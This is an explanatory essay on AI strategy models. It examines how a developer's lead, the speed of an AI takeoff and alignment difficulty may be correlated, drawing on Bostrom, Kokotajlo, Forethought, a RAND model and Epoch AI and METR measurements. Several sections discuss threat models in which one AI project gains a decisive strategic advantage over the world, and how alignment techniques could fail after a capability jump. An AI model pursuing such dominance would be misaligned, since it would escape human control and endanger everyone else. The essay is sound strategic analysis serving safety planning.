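# How lead size, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are correlated in AI strategy models

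## What does it mean for lead size, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty to be correlated?

People who plan for advanced AI often choose between strategies based on three unknowns: how far ahead the leading developer is (lead size), how fast AI improves once it can do AI research itself (takeoff speed), and how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment difficulty). Planners care whether the three go together because each strategy suits a particular combination of values. A developer with a long lead and few alignment problems has time to stop and fix them, while one with a short lead and the same problems may not. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke) matches three strategies to combinations of alignment difficulty and time remaining. How useful such advice is depends on how well the planner can judge which combinations are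 likely.

### Lead size

Lead size is how far the front-runner in AI is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in either time or capability. A clock-time lead is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is the gap in ability between them at one moment.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. This is a clock-time lead, or close to one. Epoch measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which matches the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level if it progresses at the same pace the leader did. In May 2026, Epoch reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed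 the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 index points.

Converting a lead from points to months depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A lead of 8 points is therefore about seven months of progress at the newer pace and sixteen months at the older one. Epoch measured a lead of four months, which is shorter than either, presumably because new models arrive in jumps and the frontier was above its trend line. The size of a lead also depends on which skill is measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

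Mixing up the units is an easy mistake with large consequences. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a forum post, the author withdraws an argument from 2019 for exactly this reason, having counted a lead in ideas that one project keeps to itself and then treated it as a lead in years. The illustration there is two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one of them three seconds behind. The distance between them grows, and the gap stays at three seconds. ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage, a technological and other superiority large enough to let one actor dominate the world. It means having the ability, whether or not the actor uses it, and it is a large part of why anyone worries about leads.)

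Followers close a gap by copying, hiring, spying or doing the same research later. Writers often call this catch-up "diffusion", but they use the same word for adoption, the spread of AI into use across the economy. The Chinese company Z.ai was catching up when it released a model with the hacking ability that closed models had half a year before, whereas a bank that reorganises its back office around AI is adopting it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans who fear losing to China treat the two as one, so they see Chinese strength in commercial use as a threat to the American lead in frontier capability. Catch-up and adoption can move at different speeds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, while researchers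 tracking the Danish labour market found minimal economic effects through early 2024.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. The Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, followed the usual convention of calling a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer simulation of AI progress. It can measure takeoff as the time from the "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that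 the group's later forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. A single forecaster can thus consider both fast and slow takeoff plausible, and correlations start to matter when a forecaster is uncertain in this way.

Much of the disagreement is about returns to research, meaning how much progress an extra unit of research labour yields. Better AI supplies more and better research labour, which produces better AI. This loop speeds up if AI's research judgement, its skill at choosing experiments, improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the AI Futures Project's median case, if improvements in research judgement were the only driver, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling takes less time than the last.

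A takeoff can also be fast because of a discontinuity, a sudden jump in AI capability well above the earlier trend. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, distinguishes this from the feedback loop, because a jump can happen without self-improvement. Adding one missing component could be enough, as in the paper's example of a computer emulation of a whole brain, where 99% of the work would presumably produce far less than 99% of the ability.

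Other writers define takeoff speed differently. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. This makes the pace of adoption part of takeoff speed. The definition above leaves adoption out, so an AI company could go through a fast takeoff internally while the economy hardly changed. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on an earlier period, which starts when AI falls short of humans but already has a huge impact and ends when it reaches human level. So a claim that takeoff speed is correlated with something else can be true on one definition and false on another.

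### Alignment difficulty

Alignment is the problem of making AI reliably pursue intended goals. The forum post *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* describes a range of difficulty. At the easy end, ordinary training produces AI with good enough goals without special effort. In the middle, alignment takes work, but researchers can develop methods that succeed. At the hard end, only a provably aligned AI is safe, and nobody currently knows how to build one.

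That range describes intrinsic alignment difficulty, which is how much research the problem needs regardless of the time available. Practical alignment difficulty is how hard it is to finish that research in the time available. Suppose the research takes two years. A developer could finish it during a four-year takeoff but not during a nine-month one, even though the intrinsic difficulty is the same in both cases.

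Fast takeoff and high practical difficulty go together by definition, because the time available is part of what "practical difficulty" means. A larger lead reduces practical difficulty in the same way, by giving the leader more time to work on alignment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows (quoted in Qian). *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, uses an illustrative takeoff of 18 months with a follower 6 months behind. On those numbers, a leader that used its whole lead for alignment would gain about 6 months.

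Lead size and takeoff speed are linked by definition when the lead is measured in capability, because the capability lead is the lead in time multiplied by the rate of progress. A six-month lead equals 3 index points when the frontier moves at 6 points a year and 7 points when it moves at 14. Someone who says that fast progress widens the gap may only be describing this multiplication.

People who have thought hard about it still disagree on whether the intrinsic difficulty of alignment is related to takeoff speed.

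### Correlation in a future that happens once

A correlation usually describes a pattern across many cases. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, which we can check by measuring many people. Advanced AI will arrive only once, if at all, so there is no set of cases to measure. A commenter on *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* goes further, arguing that logic or physics probably determines both alignment difficulty and takeoff speed, so no other outcome was ever possible.

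Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and the correlation describes a forecaster's uncertainty. A company about to drill a single oil well is in the same position. Whether the rock is porous and whether it holds oil were settled millions of years ago, but the geologist still gives each a probability, and learning about one should change the probability of the other. The correlation is a feature of the forecaster's joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values of several variables. People in this field often call each combination a "world".

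In a simple illustration, takeoff is either fast or slow, and alignment is either hard or easy. A forecaster gives fast takeoff and hard alignment a probability of 0.5 each, and believes that alignment is hard in 80% of the fast-takeoff worlds. The probability of fast takeoff with hard alignment is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Since fast takeoff and hard alignment each have a total probability of 0.5, fast takeoff with easy alignment and slow takeoff with hard alignment each get 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for slow takeoff with easy alignment.

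| | Hard alignment | Easy alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the variables were independent, every cell would be 0.25, but the row and column totals would be the same. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probabilities for each variable alone and still differ by a factor of 2.5 on the probability that takeoff is slow and alignment is hard.

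The 80% is a conditional probability, the chance that alignment is hard given that takeoff is fast. It equals the table cell for that combination divided by its row total, 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation for slow takeoff gives 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are correlated because these two probabilities differ, and the correlation coefficient is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The inference also works in the other direction. Someone who learned that alignment is hard should raise the chance of fast takeoff from 0.5 to 0.8, even if hard alignment does nothing to speed up AI.

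Forecasters often state conditional probabilities in words, and less often in numbers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a world where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 as one with rapid capability gains and a higher risk of decisive strategic advantage, but otherwise much like the present. The AI Futures Project gives numbers for the link between takeoff speed and how soon takeoff begins. The feedback loop is very strong, with each doubling of research speed taking less than 0.7 times as long as the last, in 17% of all its simulations and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

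That doubling of the odds is a result from the model, and it comes partly from the modellers' choice to correlate how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at research judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, was not sure whether the odds should even move in that direction. If AI takes longer to arrive, developers will have accumulated far more computing power by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

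Assuming independence is also an assumption about the joint distribution, and it is easy to make without noticing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tests its results by doubling the takeoff from 18 months to 36 and refitting the model. The chance of catastrophe when companies race is 75% in both versions. This is a reasonable way to check whether a result depends on one number, but a forecaster using the table above would expect a lower chance of catastrophe with the slower takeoff.

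### Correlation across people

"Correlation" can also refer to a link between people's opinions about these variables, rather than between the variables themselves. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the positions of the early AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and a generic sceptic. Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity and expects advanced AI to be concentrated in few hands, while the other three expect neither, so the two opinions are perfectly correlated across these four positions.

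This does not show that any of the four sees a connection. Suppose that half of a hundred experts are certain that takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the other half are certain that takeoff is slow and alignment is easy. Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are then perfectly correlated across the experts, but not within any one expert's beliefs, because a person who is certain of both has nothing left to update. Now suppose instead that all hundred hold the probabilities in the two-by-two table above. Each of them believes in a strong correlation, but if they were surveyed on the chance of fast takeoff and the chance of hard alignment, they would all give the same pair of answers, and the survey would show no correlation.

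Disagreement among experts can create a correlation in a planner's own beliefs. If half the experts expect a fast takeoff and hard alignment, and the other half expect a slow takeoff and easy alignment, a planner who can't tell which half is right and trusts them equally will give each combination a probability of 0.5. This is reasonable if the experts hold the two views together because one argument supports both, but not if they picked up both views as a set from their friends. Sarma and colleagues, who sort experts into three broad types, warn that many individuals hold hybrid views, which is a reason to be wary of treating those types as the only possibilities.

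### Where a correlation can come from

One variable may affect another. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that a faster takeoff makes leads easier to keep, because it speeds up the most advanced AI work more than the surrounding society, including the processes by which laggards catch up. It describes the size of this effect as highly uncertain.

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty may also be correlated because they have a common cause, even if neither affects the other. The standard candidate is a discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump makes takeoff fast. It may also make alignment hard because, as *takes on takeoff*, a forum post, points out, techniques that apply before the jump may stop applying after it. For instance, some methods use one AI system to supervise another, and they need the second to be only slightly smarter than the first.

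The remaining source is shared definitions, as with takeoff speed and practical alignment difficulty, where the time available is counted in both.

The source of a correlation hardly matters to someone who only wants to estimate probabilities, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the outcome. The arrows in the model behind *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* represent probabilistic influence rather than causation, so an early arrival of human-level AI can count as evidence that few breakthroughs were needed, even though it didn't cause that. Now suppose governments slow takeoff by capping the computing power that developers may use. If speed itself protects leads, the cap should help followers catch up. If a discontinuity causes both fast takeoff and hard alignment, the cap may only delay the discontinuity, and the old alignment techniques would still fail after it.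 Alignment researchers would have more time, so practical difficulty would fall, but the problem itself would be as hard as before.

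## Does a fast takeoff give the leader a larger lead?

A faster takeoff usually widens the leader's lead in capability, but it can leave the lead in calendar time unchanged or shrink it. The effect depends mostly on when the follower's own progress speeds up. A follower will fall far behind in capability if it first has to build AI as good as the leader's, but not if it benefits straight away through published research or AI it can buy.

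### Bostrom's argument

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic case that a fast takeoff gives the leader a larger lead. He compared how long takeoff lasts with how far apart the competing projects are. If takeoff lasts weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. It is then the only project with superintelligence for months, which may be long enough to stop anyone else from getting it. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably be partway through at the same time, with none of them far ahead.

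If the leader begins its takeoff six months before the follower, a three-month takeoff means the leader has already had superintelligence for three months when the follower's takeoff begins. With a five-year takeoff, the two takeoffs overlap for four and a half years. The clock-time lead is six months in both cases, so Bostrom's argument only requires that a fast takeoff not shorten the lead by much, even if it doesn't lengthen it.

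Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, likewise expect a slow takeoff to result in several powerful AI developers, because competitors would have time to catch up and a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI to others.

Bostrom also thought that the leader might pull away even if takeoff is not fast, because progress would speed up after "crossover" and the leader would get there first. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book, describes crossover as the point where most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly, which would make it hard for anyone to pull away early.

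Paul Christiano, commenting in the same discussion, agreed that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. One obstacle to such an advantage is the size of the world economy. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce ten trillion dollars of output, only about a tenth of the world's total.

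### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoffs

If slow takeoffs also tend to produce a dominant project, then takeoff speed and dominance are less closely linked than Bostrom thought. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to dominate the world.

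Kokotajlo started from how much a 30-year technological lead has been worth since industrialisation began. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939, transported back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world. It might have run out of fuel, though, because the economy of 1910 couldn't supply a modern army. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is equivalent to a 30-year lead, and leads of that length seem fairly ordinary in technology.

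Kokotajlo used a toy model to show how one project could stay far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, which a common objection says it would have to do. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also makes a project discover new ones faster, its margin grows.

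Leaks and spies would reduce a project's stock of secret discoveries, but Kokotajlo expected them to become only a little more frequent than now, because the people and institutions would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. He also expected investors or governments to support a project for several years while it kept its discoveries off the market.

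He sketched a takeoff in which the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months by the midpoint. By then, he wrote, six months would equal 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. That requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, but he started with 10 to 100 times. At that rate, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years his historical argument relied on.

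According to a later note on the post, Kokotajlo's original argument "made a big mistake" by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in years. If both projects share nothing, the time gap stays the same, as with the two cars on the motorway ramp, and the argument mostly holds.

Ideas that both projects can use shorten the leader's lead in time. Suppose the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars pushed equally by a strong wind, which provides 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the follower reaches the leader's current position much sooner than it would without the wind.

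For example, suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 its own. The follower gains 98, the same 90 public ideas and 8 of its own. If the leader has 50 more ideas than the follower, it is about six months ahead. If everything happens ten times faster, the follower gains 980 ideas a year and can make up 50 in less than three weeks. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need a margin of 490 ideas, which would take 22 years to build because its margin grows by only 20 a year.

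Kokotajlo stands by his claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that such leads are reasonably common. He also thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such an advantage. But he no longer thinks that a lead measured in years would persist on its own.

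A faster takeoff can shorten the leader's lead in clock time without making dominance less likely, because it also shortens the lead needed for dominance. If everything in the world sped up tenfold, including espionage, armies and parliaments, a six-month lead would shrink to 18 days but give the same advantage, since the same events would fit into those 18 days. Dominance becomes more likely if catch-up speeds up less than everything else, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* predicts.

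### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose AI capability doubles every 12 months and the leader is six months ahead. Six months is half the doubling time, so the leader is 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as capable as the follower. The leader then automates its research, and its doubling time falls to three months.

If the follower gets no benefit until it has automated its own research, it needs six more months to reach the point where the leader sped up. The leader's capability doubles twice in that time, so the leader is then 4 times as capable as the follower, although its clock-time lead is still six months. If the follower instead speeds up on the same day as the leader, the leader stays 1.41 times as capable, but its clock-time lead shrinks to 1.5 months, the time half a doubling now takes.

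The follower could also get part of the benefit if published research and AI bought from the leader let it double every six months until it has automated its own research. In that case, it would reach the leader's starting point in three months, during which the leader would double once.

| Follower's doubling time until it automates its own research | Clock-time lead | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
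|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no benefit) | 6 months | 4 |
| 6 months (partial benefit) | 3 months | 2 |
| 3 months (full benefit) | 1.5 months | 1.41 |

With a partial benefit, the clock-time lead halves while the capability lead grows from a ratio of 1.41 to 2. The claims that fast takeoffs erode leads and that they widen them can therefore both be true of the same race. The clock-time lead matters more to a leader that wants time for safety work, while anyone worried about one developer overpowering the rest will care more about the capability ratio.

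In this example, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stops growing once both developers have sped up, but in a runaway takeoff it would keep growing. In a simple model of a runaway takeoff, capability is proportional to 1 / (time left until some limit date). Halving the time left doubles capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the follower is on the same path, six months behind. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 18, and the ratio is 18 / 12 = 1.5. When the leader has 3 months left, the ratio is 9 / 3 = 3, and with 1 month left it is 7 / 1 = 7.

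Sharing also changes this result. If the two developers share enough that they approach the same limit date, a leader that starts out 1.5 times as capable as the follower keeps that ratio. At any point, the follower then needs a third of the time left before that date to reach the leader's current capability.

| Time the leader has left | Separate paths: clock-time lead | Separate paths: ratio | Shared limit date: clock-time lead | Shared limit date: ratio |
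|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.5 | 4 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 | 1 month | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 | 10 days | 1.5 |

Real AI can't become infinitely capable, so growth must eventually level off. A follower on the same path would reach the same ceiling six months after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities would fall back to 1. A runaway takeoff therefore gives the leader a huge but brief capability lead, which lasts longer only if the leader uses it to hold the follower back.

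### How fast might takeoff be?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives estimates that help show which of these patterns is more realistic. The paper models a company that has just automated all of its AI research, replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software. Such progress could be especially rapid because nobody has to wait for new chips, as Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued.

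Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. That is fast, but slower than the takeoff over days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible.

Forethought also gives about a 40% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months. If a follower started six months behind and kept to the old pace during those four months, the gap would grow from six months' worth of progress to 38. Forethought measures progress by effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which has been growing about tenfold a year. The leader's effective compute would therefore go from about 3 times the follower's to more than 1,000 times.

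In the first of the model's two takeoff stages, automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. The model holds computing power fixed, so the median speed-up in overall AI progress is about fourfold. That matches the fall from 12 months to 3 in the example above.

Forethought defines returns to research as the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Forethought started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to 4 to account for improvements in capability and for techniques applied after a model's main training. It then lowered the estimate to 1.2 because computing power would be fixed and good ideas would become harder to find. Its final range is 0.4 to 3.6. These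 adjustments involve a lot of judgement, and Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

With the median settings, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. With the most explosive settings it takes 26% less, compared with 50% less in the runaway example. Forethought's central case therefore looks like a large one-off speed-up followed by fairly steady growth. A six-month lead would give a much larger capability advantage than it did before the speed-up, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would not keep climbing as it does in a runaway takeoff.

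The model leaves out pauses for safety work or legal checks, which would slow the leader down. It may also overstate what full automation adds, because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. But a version with gradual automation gives similar overall results.

### What decides whether the leader pulls away?

Automation could greatly increase the share of progress that the leader makes in-house. Kokotajlo's 10% figure is for a company that relies heavily on public science. Forethought expects that, soon after full automation, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than today's number of leading human researchers. If one company has these AI researchers and keeps their discoveries to itself, public research may matter much less. This is the best reason to expect a fast takeoff to favour the leader, because automation would speed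 up progress and also make the leader less dependent on ideas its rivals can use.

That changes if the leader sells access to the same AI, since its customers may include rival developers. But a leader that keeps its AI off the market gives up revenue that could pay for further development, as Christiano argued in reply to Kokotajlo. In an economy growing very quickly, an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor a few years later compared with companies that had been selling AI all along. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for its own secret project. A fast takeoff helps a leader that withholds its AI, because the leader goes without revenue for months instead of years, and the wider economy may hardly have changed by then.

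A fast takeoff also leaves less time for theft. Suppose spies succeed once a year on average, however fast AI is improving. The leader then has about a 2% chance of getting through a four-year takeoff without a theft, and about a 61% chance of getting through a six-month one. A theft could still wipe out most of the lead at once, but the stolen AI goes out of date faster in a fast takeoff. If capability doubles every three months, a copy stolen six months ago is only a quarter as capable as the leader's latest system. The thief also needs time to learn how to use and improve the stolen AI, although good AI would help with that. All this assumes that spying doesn't speed up much, which could be wrong if AI is good at hacking.

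Computing power is harder to steal. A follower with half the leader's computing power can run fewer AI researchers and experiments. Under Forethought's median settings, it would progress at roughly 60% of the leader's pace from the same starting point. Research that takes the leader 12 months would take the follower 20, so a six-month lead would grow to 14 months. If takeoff were twice as fast, the same research would take 6 months and 10 months, and the lead would grow to only 10 months. The follower's shortage of computing power therefore lengthens the lead in calendar time, but by less when takeoff is fast.

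A follower would normally respond by building more data centres and semiconductor plants. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that data-centre projects take 1.25 to 5.5 years and semiconductor plants 2.5 to 6.5 years. If takeoff takes less than a year, the follower is limited to the hardware it already has or can buy. Over a five-year takeoff, it could build a lot, and governments would also have time to form alliances or impose controls.

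### RAND's model of leads that compound

Sytsma's report is mainly about when an early lead turns into lasting economic dominance. A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. It also warns that two countries can have equally good AI without getting equally rich from it. Sytsma therefore models two economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption, hardware and income.

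The most important number in the model measures how the gap in AI quality affects its own growth. If it is negative, the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves about every five years if nothing else affects it. If it is positive, the gap adds to its own growth, because better AI helps the leader build even better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The economies converged in about 20% of them. In about half, the leader was 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the key number, which is positive when there is an intelligence explosion, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should have been positive in about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest.

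The model produces a strong correlation between self-reinforcing AI progress and very large leads. The 20% figure for convergence is not very useful as a forecast, because five-eighths of the range Sytsma chose makes the gap self-reinforcing. The equations also let gaps grow without limit, though Sytsma notes that the gap could level off at a very large size if followers tried harder to catch up as they fell further behind.

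Extending the initial head start from 3 months to 24 made almost no difference to how often the economies converged, but it did make the gaps between them more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62%.

Leads can also compound without an intelligence explosion. Widespread use of AI generates experience that improves it, and better AI gets wider use. A richer country can spend more on hardware. These loops support Kokotajlo's view that a slow takeoff can produce a dominant leader, but they accounted for only 82 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Those 82 gaps also took longer to develop. Even with an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, so Sytsma's results are little help in predicting who would be ahead during the first few months of a takeoff.

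Sytsma's simulations suggest that leads from a fast takeoff are harder to reverse. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and tested what would happen if the follower tried to restrict the leader's AI progress and hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

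However, the link between takeoff speed and lead size is partly built into the model. To choose the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that only the leader has automated its AI research and that this makes software progress four times as fast. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for AI quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. Software had been improving at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, so the calculation gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.50.

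A faster takeoff automatically raises this number, to about 0.88 with a sixfold speed-up. The assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader is a guess made for simplicity, and Bostrom's and Kokotajlo's arguments depend on how large that share is. If the follower could copy everything, the share would be zero, and even a sixfold speed-up would not make the gap self-reinforcing.

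## Have leads grown as AI progress has sped up?

Leads have grown when measured in capability, but there is little sign that they have grown in months. Chinese models are still seven or eight months behind American ones, but AI now improves more in that time than it did in 2023. The gaps between the leading American companies are so short that one can close within days.

Recent years are a partial test of the arguments about takeoff, because the pace of AI progress changed while several developers were competing. If the pace doubles, the lead measured in months should stay the same if followers speed up later than the leader, while the lead measured in index points should stay the same if everyone speeds up at once.

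### How much has progress sped up?

The first speed-up came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster around April, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Companies had trained their models heavily on such tasks, so progress on other skills may not have sped up as much.

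A second speed-up may have started in late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

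The main evidence METR could publish is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

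Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows something useful that its rivals don't, which is how a lead in ideas would begin.

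Public models show a weaker acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had reached 27 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the doubling time on the original chart at four months. The pace therefore rose by only about 11%, and the new chart includes different tasks.

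The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. A lead on coding tests may therefore be a poor guide to who is ahead in choosing what to research.

### The leading American companies

The nearest rival to a leading American company is usually another American company. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Epoch AI scored it at 174 on the index, 5 points above the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A 5-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress at the established pace of 14 points a year, and about 2.1 months at twice that pace.

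Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. The 5-point gap, converted into months, is the time OpenAI would have needed to catch up if it had started from GPT-6 Astra on the day Fable came out, but OpenAI presumably had its next model well under way by then.

The companies were close a year earlier too. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, and their margins of error overlapped. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from around that time, also treated the three companies as effectively tied on model quality. FutureSearch predicted that the company that built the best feedback loop between AI and AI research would take the lead, and picked Anthropic.

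Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and briefly went ahead, but it hasn't left OpenAI behind. Anthropic gained 24 points in a little under a year, from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI gained 22 points in about 11 months, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Both were improving by roughly 24 or 25 points a year. Whatever sped up Anthropic's research seems to have had a counterpart at OpenAI, so this looks more like a general speedup than a leader pulling away.

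The frontier as a whole rose more slowly, from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 to Fable's 174. That is 20 points in just under a year, nearly 1.5 times the established pace and close to the 1.4 times that METR found for all developers combined. Anthropic started the year behind, so some of its faster growth was catching up. But these calculations depend on a few recent models. Epoch AI had described the frontier's progress since September 2024 as linear, with no sign of further acceleration.

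### Chinese and open-weight models

The gap between Chinese and American models is larger and easier to measure. It has averaged seven months since 2023 but has varied a good deal. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came out in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, so the method behind the 2024 speed-up had spread quickly. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139 and the best American model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 143.

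By December 2025 the gap had more than doubled. Gemini 3 Pro was at 154, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek's V3.2 were at about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. The Chinese models were therefore 9 points, or about eight months, behind. These scores have margins of error of about 2 to 8 points. January 2025 was also an unusually good moment for China, so the change over that year probably exaggerates the longer trend.

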